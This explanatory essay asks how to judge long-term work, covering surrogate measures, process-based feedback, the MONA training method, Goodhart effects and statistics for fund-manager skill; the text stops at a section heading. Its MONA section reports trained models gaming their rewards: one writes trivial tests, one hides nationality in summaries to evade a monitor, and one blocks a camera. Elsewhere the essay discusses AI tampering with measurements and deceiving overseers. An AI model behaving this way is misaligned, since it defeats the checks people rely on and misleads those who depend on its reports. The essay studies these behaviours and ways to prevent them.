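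The approach therefore suits work that people do repeatedly, in similar conditions, with records that go back further than the horizon. Online platforms are the obvious case. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Most of these experiments last between three days and three months, though the companies care about results over quarters and years. A typical problem is to use a week of clicks and return visits to predict how a change in the ranking of posts will affect use of the site in six months. Changing a chatbot's instructions poses much the same problem.

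Such companies can even do without surrogacy. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, point out that customers often keep receiving a treatment after the early measurements stop, so it can keep affecting them in ways those measurements don't capture. From 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, they picked those whose early effects most resembled a new experiment's, and used how those effects changed over time to predict the new experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days. Each past experiment counts as one case, so the method needs many experiments that ran to the end. The workshop's experts said few platforms have that many, and concluded that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for a company that plans to use early measures afterward. They also expected simple early measures to do badly for new products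 and radical changes to old ones.

That last warning applies to much strategy and policy work. The city council from the flood example could use early measures for parts of its adviser's memo. Builders have finished many flood barriers, so an engineer can say what a first-year cost overrun usually means for the final bill, or what seepage in a small flood means for a large one. But the council also wants to know whether a barrier was a better use of $200 million than moving houses off the low ground. To answer that, it would need records of many similar cities that chose one or the other and then waited decades for a flood. The council also has no control group. The index estimates a treatment's average effect across many people, and the memo was one piece of advice to one city.

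Another difficulty with strategy is that a good strategy is sometimes good because nobody has tried it. Suppose a firm spends heavily for five years on a network of charging stations, expecting to profit once most drivers own electric cars. Old records would show that firms with five years of losses mostly fail, so an index learned from them would give this firm a low score, perhaps rightly. But it would give the same score to a firm that was losing money through incompetence, unless the records included enough firms that lost money on purpose and covered enough time to show how they did.

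## The case for judging the work itself at completion

Someone who read the two firms' plans on the day they were written could probably tell the firms apart in an afternoon, even if their accounts looked the same for the first five years. The firm that was losing money on purpose would have a forecast of electric car sales, an estimate of what each charging station costs and earns, and a date by which it would give up if drivers didn't come. The badly run firm would have none of these.

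People who would grade the work itself favor process-based feedback, a grade based only on the work and its reasoning, not on what happens afterward. For the flood memo, that means checking its data, costs and alternatives, and the barrier's effects on people downstream. The council can do all of this before it pays.

Work that nobody uses can also be judged at completion. A ministry that shelves a pensions paper can still tell whether the author worked out who would lose from the reform. A prototype battery shows only that the chemistry works in a laboratory, but an engineer can judge from the materials and design whether a factory could make it cheaply. On this view, the assessment made at handover stands regardless of later events.

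### Trusting the method when no result will come

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit research lab, argued in 2022 that AI developers should train systems by judging the work itself. They pointed out that people already trust a lot of work because of how it was done. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by the sediment around them, and they date the sediment by the trace that the Earth's magnetic field left in its iron-bearing minerals. Nobody can go back and check the date, so confidence in it depends on the reasoning.

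They argue that AI systems that learn only from outcomes will improve fastest at things like holding people's attention or persuading them in short conversations, and will lag at long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. This is because a developer can easily collect data on what happens thirty minutes after a system acts, but not thirty years after. Their other argument is that a capable enough system may tamper with the measurements, or with the institutions that make them, a safety concern that resembles Byrnes's worry that an AI would seize its reward button.

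Process-based feedback requires someone to break a long task into short pieces that each make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate and grade them. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this the fundamental problem. Their example is a person who wants to know whether to take iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, then searches for studies. It checks whether each study had participants similar to this person, was a randomized trial, and has glaring flaws. It discards the studies that fail and summarizes the rest. A grader can check any of these steps without waiting to see whether the person's health improves.

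Ought doubted that developers would choose process-based systems unprompted. In image recognition and language processing, systems built from separate, understandable parts lost out to systems trained as a whole on the final score, which did much better. Training the whole system on one score also changes what each part does, so people can no longer check the parts separately, and the change is hard to reverse. Ought hoped that well-designed process-based systems would reject changes that blurred the role of each part. A commenter on its essay asked why a company would build in such a rule when dropping it would improve its results. Another objection in the comments was that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent defining the desired outcome more carefully.

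### Predicting what people would approve of

Grading every step takes more human attention than most organizations can spare. To reduce the human work, Drexler suggested using an AI model that predicts which actions and events people approve of. Developers could train it on news, history, novels, advice columns and court records, which describe what people do and how others judge it. They could also invite volunteers to fool it with difficult cases, then train it on its mistakes.

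A planning system could use such a model to drop options whose predictable side effects people would find unacceptable. When the model predicted that people would be concerned but was uncertain whether they would approve, the system would refer the option to a person, so people would mostly review the doubtful cases.

Drexler acknowledged that the model is limited because it predicts what people would think of an event, not whether the event will happen. Suppose the flood barrier would push water onto a village downstream. The model could predict that people would object to flooding the village, but this helps the council only if someone has already calculated that the village would flood. The model can be used to evaluate even a perverse plan, but only by the consequences someone has foreseen.

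### How MONA changes what a step earns

Grading each step of an AI system's reasoning, as researchers have done, doesn't remove the incentive to game the result if training adds the grades together and passes later rewards back to earlier steps. Such training favors a process that looks good and also leads to a high final score, so a system may learn to use an early step to make a later one easier to pass.

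*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. It is multi-step when earning the reward takes at least two steps and no single step would be enough. MONA stands for Myopic (short-sighted) Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method developed at Google DeepMind.

Let rᵢ be the reward for step i in an episode of T steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

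rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱr_T

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum gives each step credit for everything that follows it. MONA keeps only the immediate reward and adds Aᵢ, the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the step improves future prospects:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The system can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can recognize their value in advance. In practice, the researchers split each run into single-step episodes, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and train as usual.

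Suppose an AI adviser works for the council in two steps. First it drafts ten criteria for judging a flood memo, and an official marks the list for relevance. Then it writes the memo and earns the share of the criteria that the memo meets. It could draft a demanding list, with items such as "compares the barrier with moving houses", or an easy one, with items such as "states the height of the barrier". The marks might be:

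| | Mark for the list | Mark for the memo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding list | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy list | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

With γ = 1, the easy list earns a higher total than the demanding one (1.8 against 1.5), so ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the habit of writing easy lists. The official gave the easy list itself a lower mark, but the perfect mark for the memo outweighs that. MONA treats the official's mark for the list as the approval at the first step, where the demanding list gets 0.9 and the easy one 0.8, so it strengthens the habit of writing demanding lists. At the second step, it trains the adviser to meet whatever list it has. The adviser ends up with a lower total, and the council gets a better memo.

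The official did not have to notice the trick. If the official had given both lists 0.9, MONA would have given the system no reason to favor the easy one, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would have pushed the system toward it even more strongly. But if the official had preferred the easy list, MONA, like ordinary reinforcement learning, would have taught the system to write easy lists.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved two results about how well such a system can perform. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible system would earn, MONA finds the best possible behavior. More realistically, if the approval equals the reward that an expert would earn by taking over after this step, the system earns at least as much as the expert, because it departs from what the expert would do only when another action has a higher total of immediate reward and approval. An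 overseer can therefore train a system that outperforms the expert whose judgment supplies the approval.

### The experiments

The researchers built tasks where they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to find a trick. In the two main tasks, both methods received the same grades at every step and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

The programming task resembles the council example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The system then wrote the solution and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the solution passed, minus a penalty for long code. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained each method ten times.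 They had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve.

After about 500 training steps, the system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high reward but did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA system earned less reward but did better on the good tests. It also tried the trick during training, but training never strengthened that behavior. The grader didn't reward varied tests, so this was close to the case in which the official marks both lists the same.

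In the loan task, the system read an invented loan application, summarized it without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while comparing the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. The best possible average without using nationality was therefore

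0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

and a system that used nationality could reach 1. A monitor penalized any mention or hint of nationality in the summary.

Over five runs, MONA scored about as well as a system can without using nationality, and ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher. The monitor rarely caught either system. To find out how the ordinary system did better, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary system's performance fell sharply, and MONA's didn't change. The ordinary system had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, marked for acceptance in the rigged data, the summary praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with identical finances, it warned of very little disposable income.

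The monitor didn't cause the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the system still signaled nationality through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The last task, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. The system should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point, so a system that first blocks the camera with a box can push in two. A neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera, while one trained with MONA learned to push in one box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data that the researchers released. The ordinary system cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, while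 MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

In the game, the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the training looked. Looking further ahead made cheating more common but often helped the system finish the task. When they added random errors to the approval, the training had to look further ahead for the system to do well, though they could still find settings at which it did well without cheating. With no approval at all, the training also had to look further ahead before the system could learn the task. When they started with a system that always cheated, training it with MONA stopped the cheating.

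The MONA paper also reports a task in which two AI agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this, for example by signaling through the size of their opening bids, but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Since ordinary training produced no lasting collusion, the task couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

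The three successful experiments are good evidence that passing later rewards back to earlier steps produces these tricks, because the researchers changed nothing else. They are weaker evidence that MONA would work on a strategy memo. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and no person graded them. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers computed the approval from a system that already played the game properly, so the overseer effectively knew the right answer.

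### When the overseer looks at the result

An overseer might want to improve its approval of a step by checking what the step leads to. The researchers tried this in the loan task by giving each summary to a copy of the model that they didn't train, letting the copy make the loan decision, and basing the summary's approval on the result. The model being trained learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the applicant's nationality again determined the decisions.

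Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank approval methods by how much they depend on results. In the safest, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is very restrictive, because judging a plan is easier than carrying one out, so they generally recommend that the overseer instead predict how useful the step will be to the system. Using a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. In the method most dependent on results, the overseer waits for the real outcome, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

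This makes it hard to combine MONA with the early measures that predict late results. If the council based its approval of the barrier's design on the first year's costs and seepage, it would know more about the design, but it would also give an AI adviser a reason to make the first year look good, which is the kind of incentive MONA is meant to remove.

Heath, an independent researcher, has tested what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve. He trained two simple models on recorded games of Camera Dropbox, one to predict whether the system would play as intended and the other whether it would cheat. He used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run the system never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He used at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings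 only once. As he says, a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating may mean little. Still, the result suggests that a good overseer is hard to replace, even in a simple game with one hole and two boxes.

### As far as the overseer can see

In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because an overseer would mark it down. Go has exact rules for winning, so ordinary reinforcement learning is a better choice there. In strategy or policy, the overseer often can't tell whether a baffling plan is brilliant or merely exploits a flaw in the grading, and MONA gives up both kinds. The researchers thought this tradeoff was not worthwhile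 for the AI systems of early 2025, whose tricks people could usually spot and correct, but that it might be necessary for systems far more capable than their overseers.

MONA also does not help with a trick that takes only one step. In the programming task, a system could still write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. An AI adviser that hands in a complete memo has taken one very large step, so under MONA it would still have a strong incentive to make the memo look better than it is. MONA does not guarantee protection against a longer trick either, since each step of the trick might look good to the overseer.

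The researchers propose making each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. The council could approve the adviser's list of options before any calculations begin, then the flood model, then the cost estimates, and finally the recommendation. They add that the overseer can take a long time over each judgment, because this happens during training. An approval could be based on a tournament between rival proposals or on a whole research project. The overseer could also let the system explain an action before grading it. This might lead the overseer to approve some surprising but good actions it would otherwise reject, but it would also give the system a chance to argue for bad ones.

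Drexler would give the overseer critics, AI systems as capable as the one that made the plan, to look for problems in it. A critic that noticed the plan would flood the village downstream would make up for the approval model's blind spot, because people already know what they think of flooding a village. He argues that critics and planners are unlikely to collude, because collusion would require unusual and fragile conditions.

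Splitting up the judgment helps most when each part has its own expert. A hydrologist can check the river record, and an engineer can check the cost of the wall. But whether $200 million is better spent on the barrier or on moving houses depends on all of their answers, and on how much the city cares about keeping neighborhoods together. Stuhlmüller and Byun treat dividing up a task as another step that people can demonstrate and grade, and combining the answers would have to be one too. If the judge gets that step wrong, the council can build the wrong thing even when every calculation in the memo is correct.

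## The case that criteria checked at completion reward the wrong things

Once advisers know what the council checks before it pays, they have a reason to spend more time on those things and less on everything else. If officials check the river record, the arithmetic and the cost estimates, the council will get careful records, arithmetic and estimates. It may get less thought about whether to build a barrier at all, because hardly anyone can judge that at handover.

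Rewarding a measure weakens its link to the goal it is meant to track. This is called the Goodhart effect, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Pessimists expect the effect to get worse as the worker becomes more capable.

### Ten hours to divide

Holmström and Milgrom's economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) deals with jobs in which the employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, or only some dimensions of a single task. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as encouraging curiosity.

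Suppose the flood adviser has ten hours. The adviser can spend m hours checking calculations, which the council can measure, and u hours looking for alternatives to a barrier, which it can't. An hour of the unmeasured work is worth twice as much to the city:

score = m

value = m + 2u, where m + u = 10

| | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
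| All measured | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

On a flat fee, the adviser earns the same however the time is split, and may as well split it evenly, as the council asks. Then the council offers a bonus for each measured hour. The adviser moves all ten hours to the calculations, the score rises from 5 to 10, and the value falls from 15 to 10. The council sees only the score, so it would conclude that the bonus had worked.

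If the adviser has no preference between the two kinds of work, even a tiny bonus is enough to move all ten hours to the measured kind. Most people take some pride in the unmeasured part, so in practice they would move fewer hours. But the total value is 20 − m, where m is the number of hours spent on measured work, so each hour that moves adds one to the score and takes one from the value.

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to pay no bonus for either task. A worker who doesn't mind which task fills the day will do both only if an extra hour of each pays the same. The council can't pay a bonus for hours it can't see, so it shouldn't pay one for the visible hours either. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2018) said it is typically best to avoid strong incentives, citing the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to raise their bonuses.

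The remedy assumes that the worker will put in a decent number of hours without a bonus. If the bonus persuaded the adviser to work 16 hours instead of ten, all on calculations, the city would get a value of 16, slightly more than 15. An employer whose staff would otherwise do very little may therefore be right to pay for the score, even though it distorts the work.

The council would not see the problem in its old records. Suppose all its past advisers worked for flat fees and split their time evenly, but some worked longer than others. One who worked eight hours scored 4 and delivered a value of 12, and one who worked twelve hours scored 6 and delivered 18. The value in these records is always three times the score, so an index built from them would predict a value of 30 for a score of 10. When the council starts paying for the score, it gets a score of 10 but a value of only 10. Paying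 for early measures is likely to break the comparability that a surrogate index needs.

### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a whole society could end up rewarding the wrong things. In his example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and repeat the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because the answer depends on whether she would help create the kind of society he wants. Nobody can learn to give that help by trial and error, so the helper has to understand why a particular kind of help leads to good results.

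Christiano lists similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper versus increasing their control over resources. For the council, the pair is writing a memo that convinces councillors versus writing one that leads to the right decision.

People already find the measurable goal in each pair easier to pursue. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies. Suppose one draft memo in a thousand contains an argument that would win over any council but is wrong. An adviser who writes five drafts has about a 0.5% chance of writing one. An AI system that writes 10,000 drafts and submits whichever scores best will almost certainly find one, even if nobody designed it to deceive.

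In the future Christiano describes, companies still make profits, but increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces drive down complaints and create a false sense of security. Investors who want to do some good are surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke summarized the danger as people handing over more and more decisions while the measures still track what they want, then being unable to take those decisions back once the measures stop doing so. Clarke also pointed out that Christiano's essay doesn't make clear why they couldn't.

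People may not notice when work that looks acceptable has gone wrong. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano imagined developers who train AI systems to do things that people would rate as acceptable if they watched a video of the results. He thinks this could prevent obvious disasters, such as robots killing people. But in this scenario the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because the problem would involve facts too complicated for people to understand. This is a serious objection to judging the work itself, although Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

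In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) applied a similar argument to AI systems that do AI research. He thinks such systems would mostly get better at tests if they were shut away in a data center, whereas many people in the industry expect them to improve themselves quickly and soon become superhuman at everything else. His example is SWE-bench, which tests AI systems on fixing problems in real software projects. According to Reed, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept.

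For most work, he argues, developers have plenty of writing about the task but no record of anyone doing it. Training a system on that writing is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games, and it rewards advice that looks good over advice that works. Simulation can't supply the missing record, because some of the information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows which product customers will prefer until customers can buy it.

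The maintainers would accept more than half of the fixes, so the SWE-bench score does carry information and is weaker support for this than it may seem. Reed also says that his claim about missing data is partly a guess. He proposes putting AI systems to work throughout the economy and learning from what happens. That should help where results come quickly, as in sales, but learning from a ten-year strategy would still take ten years.

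### Is it inevitable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when rewarding one thing in place of another could never backfire. They compare policies, where a policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true goal, and J₂(π) the average it earns under the proxy. The proxy is "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

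J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is unhackable if no switch from one policy to another would raise the proxy score while making the actual outcome worse.

Their main theorem concerns policies that can vary smoothly, for example by changing the probability of each action. In that case, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true goal does or give them all the same score.

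Suppose an adviser can write careless, decent or excellent memos, and the proxy ranks the three correctly but scores decent ones too high. The adviser can also produce a mix, for instance by taking on so much work that 60% of the memos are excellent and 40% careless.

| | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 4 | 8 |
| Excellent | 10 | 10 |
| 60% excellent, 40% careless | 6 | 6 |

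An adviser who switches from the mixture to decent memos every time raises the average proxy score from 6 to 8 but lowers the true value from 6 to 4. Such a switch can be ruled out only if the proxy scores decent memos at their true value, 4 out of 10. The same argument applies to every other policy, so the proxy has to match the goal everywhere. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

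If there is only a limited list of policies and no mixing, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided the policies differ enough from one another. Skalse and colleagues first said that two different policies were enough, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition. With only two memos of different quality, any proxy that tells them apart must rank them either correctly or backward. With the three memos above, the council could use a pass mark that gives careless memos 0 and the other two 10. That mark never rewards a change for the worse, but it also gives the adviser no reason to write an excellent memo instead of a decent one.

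Leaving things out of the proxy is sometimes safe. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because the robot would score higher for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, the omitted items together must matter no more than any single item the proxy includes. The council's marking of the flood memo fails this test badly if it covers the arithmetic but not the choice between a barrier and moving houses.

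The theorem doesn't show that rewarding a proxy will go wrong in practice. A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, however small the reversal is and however unlikely the system is to find it. The definition also counts harmless cases, where the proxy gives a low score to behavior that would be wonderful. As Skalse and colleagues say, a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score wouldn't reward one. They suggest that later work should ignore small reversals and weigh the others by how likely training is to reach them.

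*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict test. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true goal are correlated. A proxy fails the test, and counts as hackable, only if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true goal than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a faulty proxy produces one that passes. The ten-hour example fails because a value of 10 is worse than the 15 the city got from a flat fee.

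All this assumes one true goal to compare the proxy with. Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, argues that abstract goals usually have several meanings, so no single concrete measure can capture them. The council wants a safe city at a price worth paying, but its members may disagree about the price. If they do, an honest adviser couldn't settle the question, and neither could waiting for the flood.

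### When a measure keeps working

Skalse and colleagues conclude that people must limit either the policies a system can choose from or how hard it optimizes the proxy. The models above also suggest conditions under which a measure can remain reliable under optimization.

Criteria checked at completion work best when the measured and unmeasured work help each other. Suppose the adviser can't get the calculations right without studying the alternatives, and the score is m × u ÷ 5, where m is the hours spent on calculations and u the hours spent on alternatives. An even split of the ten hours scores 5, a split of six hours to four scores 4.8, and spending all ten on calculations scores nothing. A bonus for the score then keeps the adviser at the even split. Many good tests work like this. For example, it is hard to get high marks in a long oral exam without understanding the subject.

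A measure also remains useful if good work is the easiest way to score well. In the MONA programming task, the system would have gained little by writing trivial tests if its reward had depended on the tests the researchers held back. The council could hire a hydrologist to rerun the flood model from the raw river data, which would make a false result harder to produce than an honest one. More capable advisers find it easier both to do honest work and to fake it, so the council has to keep checking which takes less effort.

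Alternatively, the council can audit memos, provided it picks them at random and investigates them in depth. Suppose it pays advisers 1 for each measured hour and audits one memo in ten. To make an unmeasured hour pay as well on average, it must pay 10 for each one an audit uncovers. If advisers know in advance which memos will be audited, they will do the unmeasured work only on those. An auditor who only rechecks the arithmetic learns nothing new. Even a deep audit at the handover can establish only how seriously the adviser considered moving the houses, not whether the city will be glad of the choice.

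### Whether reality corrects the measures

Some critics of Christiano think people will notice bad measures and drop them, as they have before. One reader of the essay pointed to George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented a fast method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. When Dantzig used it to plan his own diet, the computer's solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list, the solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he went back to eating sensibly. Dantzig could see that the vinegar answer was absurd before he drank any, but the council has no such warning when a memo is persuasive but mistaken.

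Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that new technology usually does more good than harm, and that a search engine built around easily measured targets still gives people far better access to information than they had before. He added that someone writing a few centuries ago could have had the same worry about machines overtaking human muscle. Christiano replied that people could use physical power for any long-term goal, whereas automated reasoning may serve some goals better than others, especially those that resemble what developers can train on.

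The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that the large literature on people who hire others to act for them has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses in them are modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king would be worse off with more capable advisers. Christiano answered that those models make the employer perfectly rational too. He added that if the neighboring king also gets brilliant advisers, the child has to defer to his own advisers more and more to keep up.

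Ngo's strongest argument is that organizations that chase shallow measures should lose to competitors that don't, if real outcomes determine who succeeds. A firm that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximizes *sustainable* growth, and a firm that maximizes short-term customer retention loses its customers in the long run. He made an exception for organizations whose success depends on politicians who look only at simple measures.

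Christiano replied that making money and surviving over the long term are easy to measure too, and that firms do well partly because their short-term measures lead toward those goals. He thinks nonprofits are likewise better at goals that a bottom-line figure can measure. On this view, competition favors organizations with measurable long-term goals but doesn't help much with goals that nobody can measure.

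Both may be right about firms, which eventually run out of money if they are badly wrong. The flood adviser is closer to Ngo's exception, because the council will probably decide whether to rehire the adviser long before a flood comes. An adviser who works for one city may retire without learning whether the advice was good. But a firm that advises fifty cities on separate rivers has a 39% chance each year that at least one city will have a hundred-year flood, so it has more reason to care whether its barriers hold.

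## How many results it takes to tell skill from luck

A firm that advises fifty cities can expect floods to test about five of its barriers in a decade, and five results are too few to reliably tell a good adviser from a poor one. Fund managers should be among the easiest people to judge by results, because they get a new result every day the market opens, and investors have decades of records and good reason to study them.

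### A good manager and thirty-six years

An investor's alpha is their return minus that of a benchmark with equal risk. Suppose a manager's true alpha is 2% a year, or $20 million on a $1 billion fund, and luck makes the fund's annual lead over the benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. In about two years out of three, the fund will finish between 4 points behind the benchmark and 8 points ahead.

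Good and bad luck partly cancel over time. After T years, the luck left in the average is the volatility divided by the square root of T. The statistic t compares the alpha with that remaining luck:

t = alpha ÷ (volatility ÷ √T)

Statisticians usually look for a t of about 2, because a manager with no skill has only about a 2.5% chance of getting there. Solving for T gives the years needed:

T = (t × volatility ÷ alpha)²

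For this manager, reaching an expected t of 2 takes (2 × 6 ÷ 2)², or 36 years. Even then, about half of equally good managers will fall short of 2. An 80% chance of detecting the skill requires an expected t of 2.8, which takes (2.8 × 6 ÷ 2)², or about 71 years.

Checking the returns more often doesn't separate skill from luck any sooner. In one trading day the manager earns about 1/250 of the year's alpha but is exposed to about 1/16 of the year's volatility, so each day provides very little evidence, and having more days only makes up for that. The manager could shorten the wait by spreading the money over more independent bets, which lowers volatility. With the same alpha and a volatility of 2%, four years would be enough.

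The minimum deferral for British bankers' bonuses is four years. Over that period, the manager with a volatility of 6% trails the benchmark about one time in four, and a manager with no skill beats it half the time.

A very high t-statistic can also be a sign of fraud. *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes*, a set of teaching notes on the economist John Cochrane's website, gives the example of Bernie Madoff, whose fund reported made-up returns that were too steady to be luck.

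### The best of two thousand

Investors look at thousands of funds and notice the ones at the top, rather than picking a manager at random and then running a test. Among 2,000 funds with no skill, about 50 will reach a t-statistic of 2 by luck, and those are the ones that advertise.

A higher threshold can allow for the number of funds tested. Requiring a t-statistic of about 4.2 from each of the 2,000 funds limits the chance that even one passes by luck to one in forty. Our manager would need 160 years of results to have an even chance of reaching that threshold.

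Suppose instead that 100 of the 2,000 funds have an alpha of 2% and the rest have none, and that every fund has a ten-year record and a volatility of 6%. About 18 of the skilled funds will reach a t of 2, along with about 48 of the others. An investor who picks one of these funds at random has only a 28% chance of getting a skilled one, and about 82 of the 100 skilled funds won't be among them.

Real investors don't know how many funds are skilled, and economists have argued about it for decades. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) studied American stock-picking funds from 1984 to 2006. Their sample averaged 1,308 funds at a time. They subtracted each fund's measured alpha from its returns, which left returns that reflected luck but no skill. Then they redrew the months at random 10,000 times to see how widely the funds' results would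 spread by chance alone.

After fees, the funds as a group trailed their benchmarks by 0.8% to 1.0% a year, and few showed enough skill to cover their costs. Before fees, their results varied more than luck could explain, so some managers were better than others. Fama and French estimated that true alphas before fees have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. By that estimate, a manager with an alpha of 1.25% is better than 84% of managers, but would need 92 years to reach a t-statistic of 2 at a volatility of 6%.

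The method can show that some managers have skill without identifying which ones. With over a thousand funds, it measures the overall spread of results precisely, but each fund's own record is still mostly noise. That may be enough for a regulator or a pension adviser, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to renew one manager's contract.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated how many of 2,076 funds that existed between 1975 and 2006 were skilled. They used the funds whose results looked most like chance to estimate how many funds had an alpha of zero after fees, then calculated how many of those would look good by luck. They subtracted that number from the total number of funds that looked good to estimate how many were skilled. They estimated that 75.4% of funds had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive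 alpha, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. In early 1990, the share with positive alpha had been 14.4%.

The count depends on the assumption that skilled funds stand out. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tested this on simulated funds whose true alphas they had set. Barras and colleagues' method labeled 65% of the funds with an alpha of plus or minus 2% as zero-alpha funds, and it still mislabeled 30% at plus or minus 3.5%. Barras and colleagues had checked the method on simulated records of 384 months, while real funds average about 150 months. More funds wouldn't have fixed the problem, and even two hundred years of data might not have been enough.

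They also noticed that the published figures don't fit together. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if three-quarters of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least that many should have positive alpha before expenses. The method finds that about 10% do, which is hard to explain unless the method misses a lot of skill.

Fama and French's test has a similar weakness. In *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020), Harvey and Liu added skill to the data and found that the test could still, with high probability, report that no fund had any. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2022), also by Harvey and Liu, attributes the problem to funds with short histories. The test's random redrawing sometimes leaves such a fund with even fewer months than it had, and a handful of months can produce an enormous t-statistic by chance. The test then overstates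 how much luck can explain and misses real skill. An earlier test by Kosowski and three coauthors, which had found many skilled funds, finds skill even when no fund has any. After correcting for the short histories, Harvey and Liu got a result between those of the two tests.

So economists studying much the same records of thousands of funds still disagree about whether good managers are rare or just hard to identify. Barras and colleagues nevertheless used past results to select a group of funds each year from the extreme top of the rankings, choosing from even nearer the top when their estimate of luck was higher. The group earned an alpha of 1.45% a year from 1980 to 2006. An investor who can hold many likely winners doesn't need to know which of them are skilled.

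### When success changes the measure

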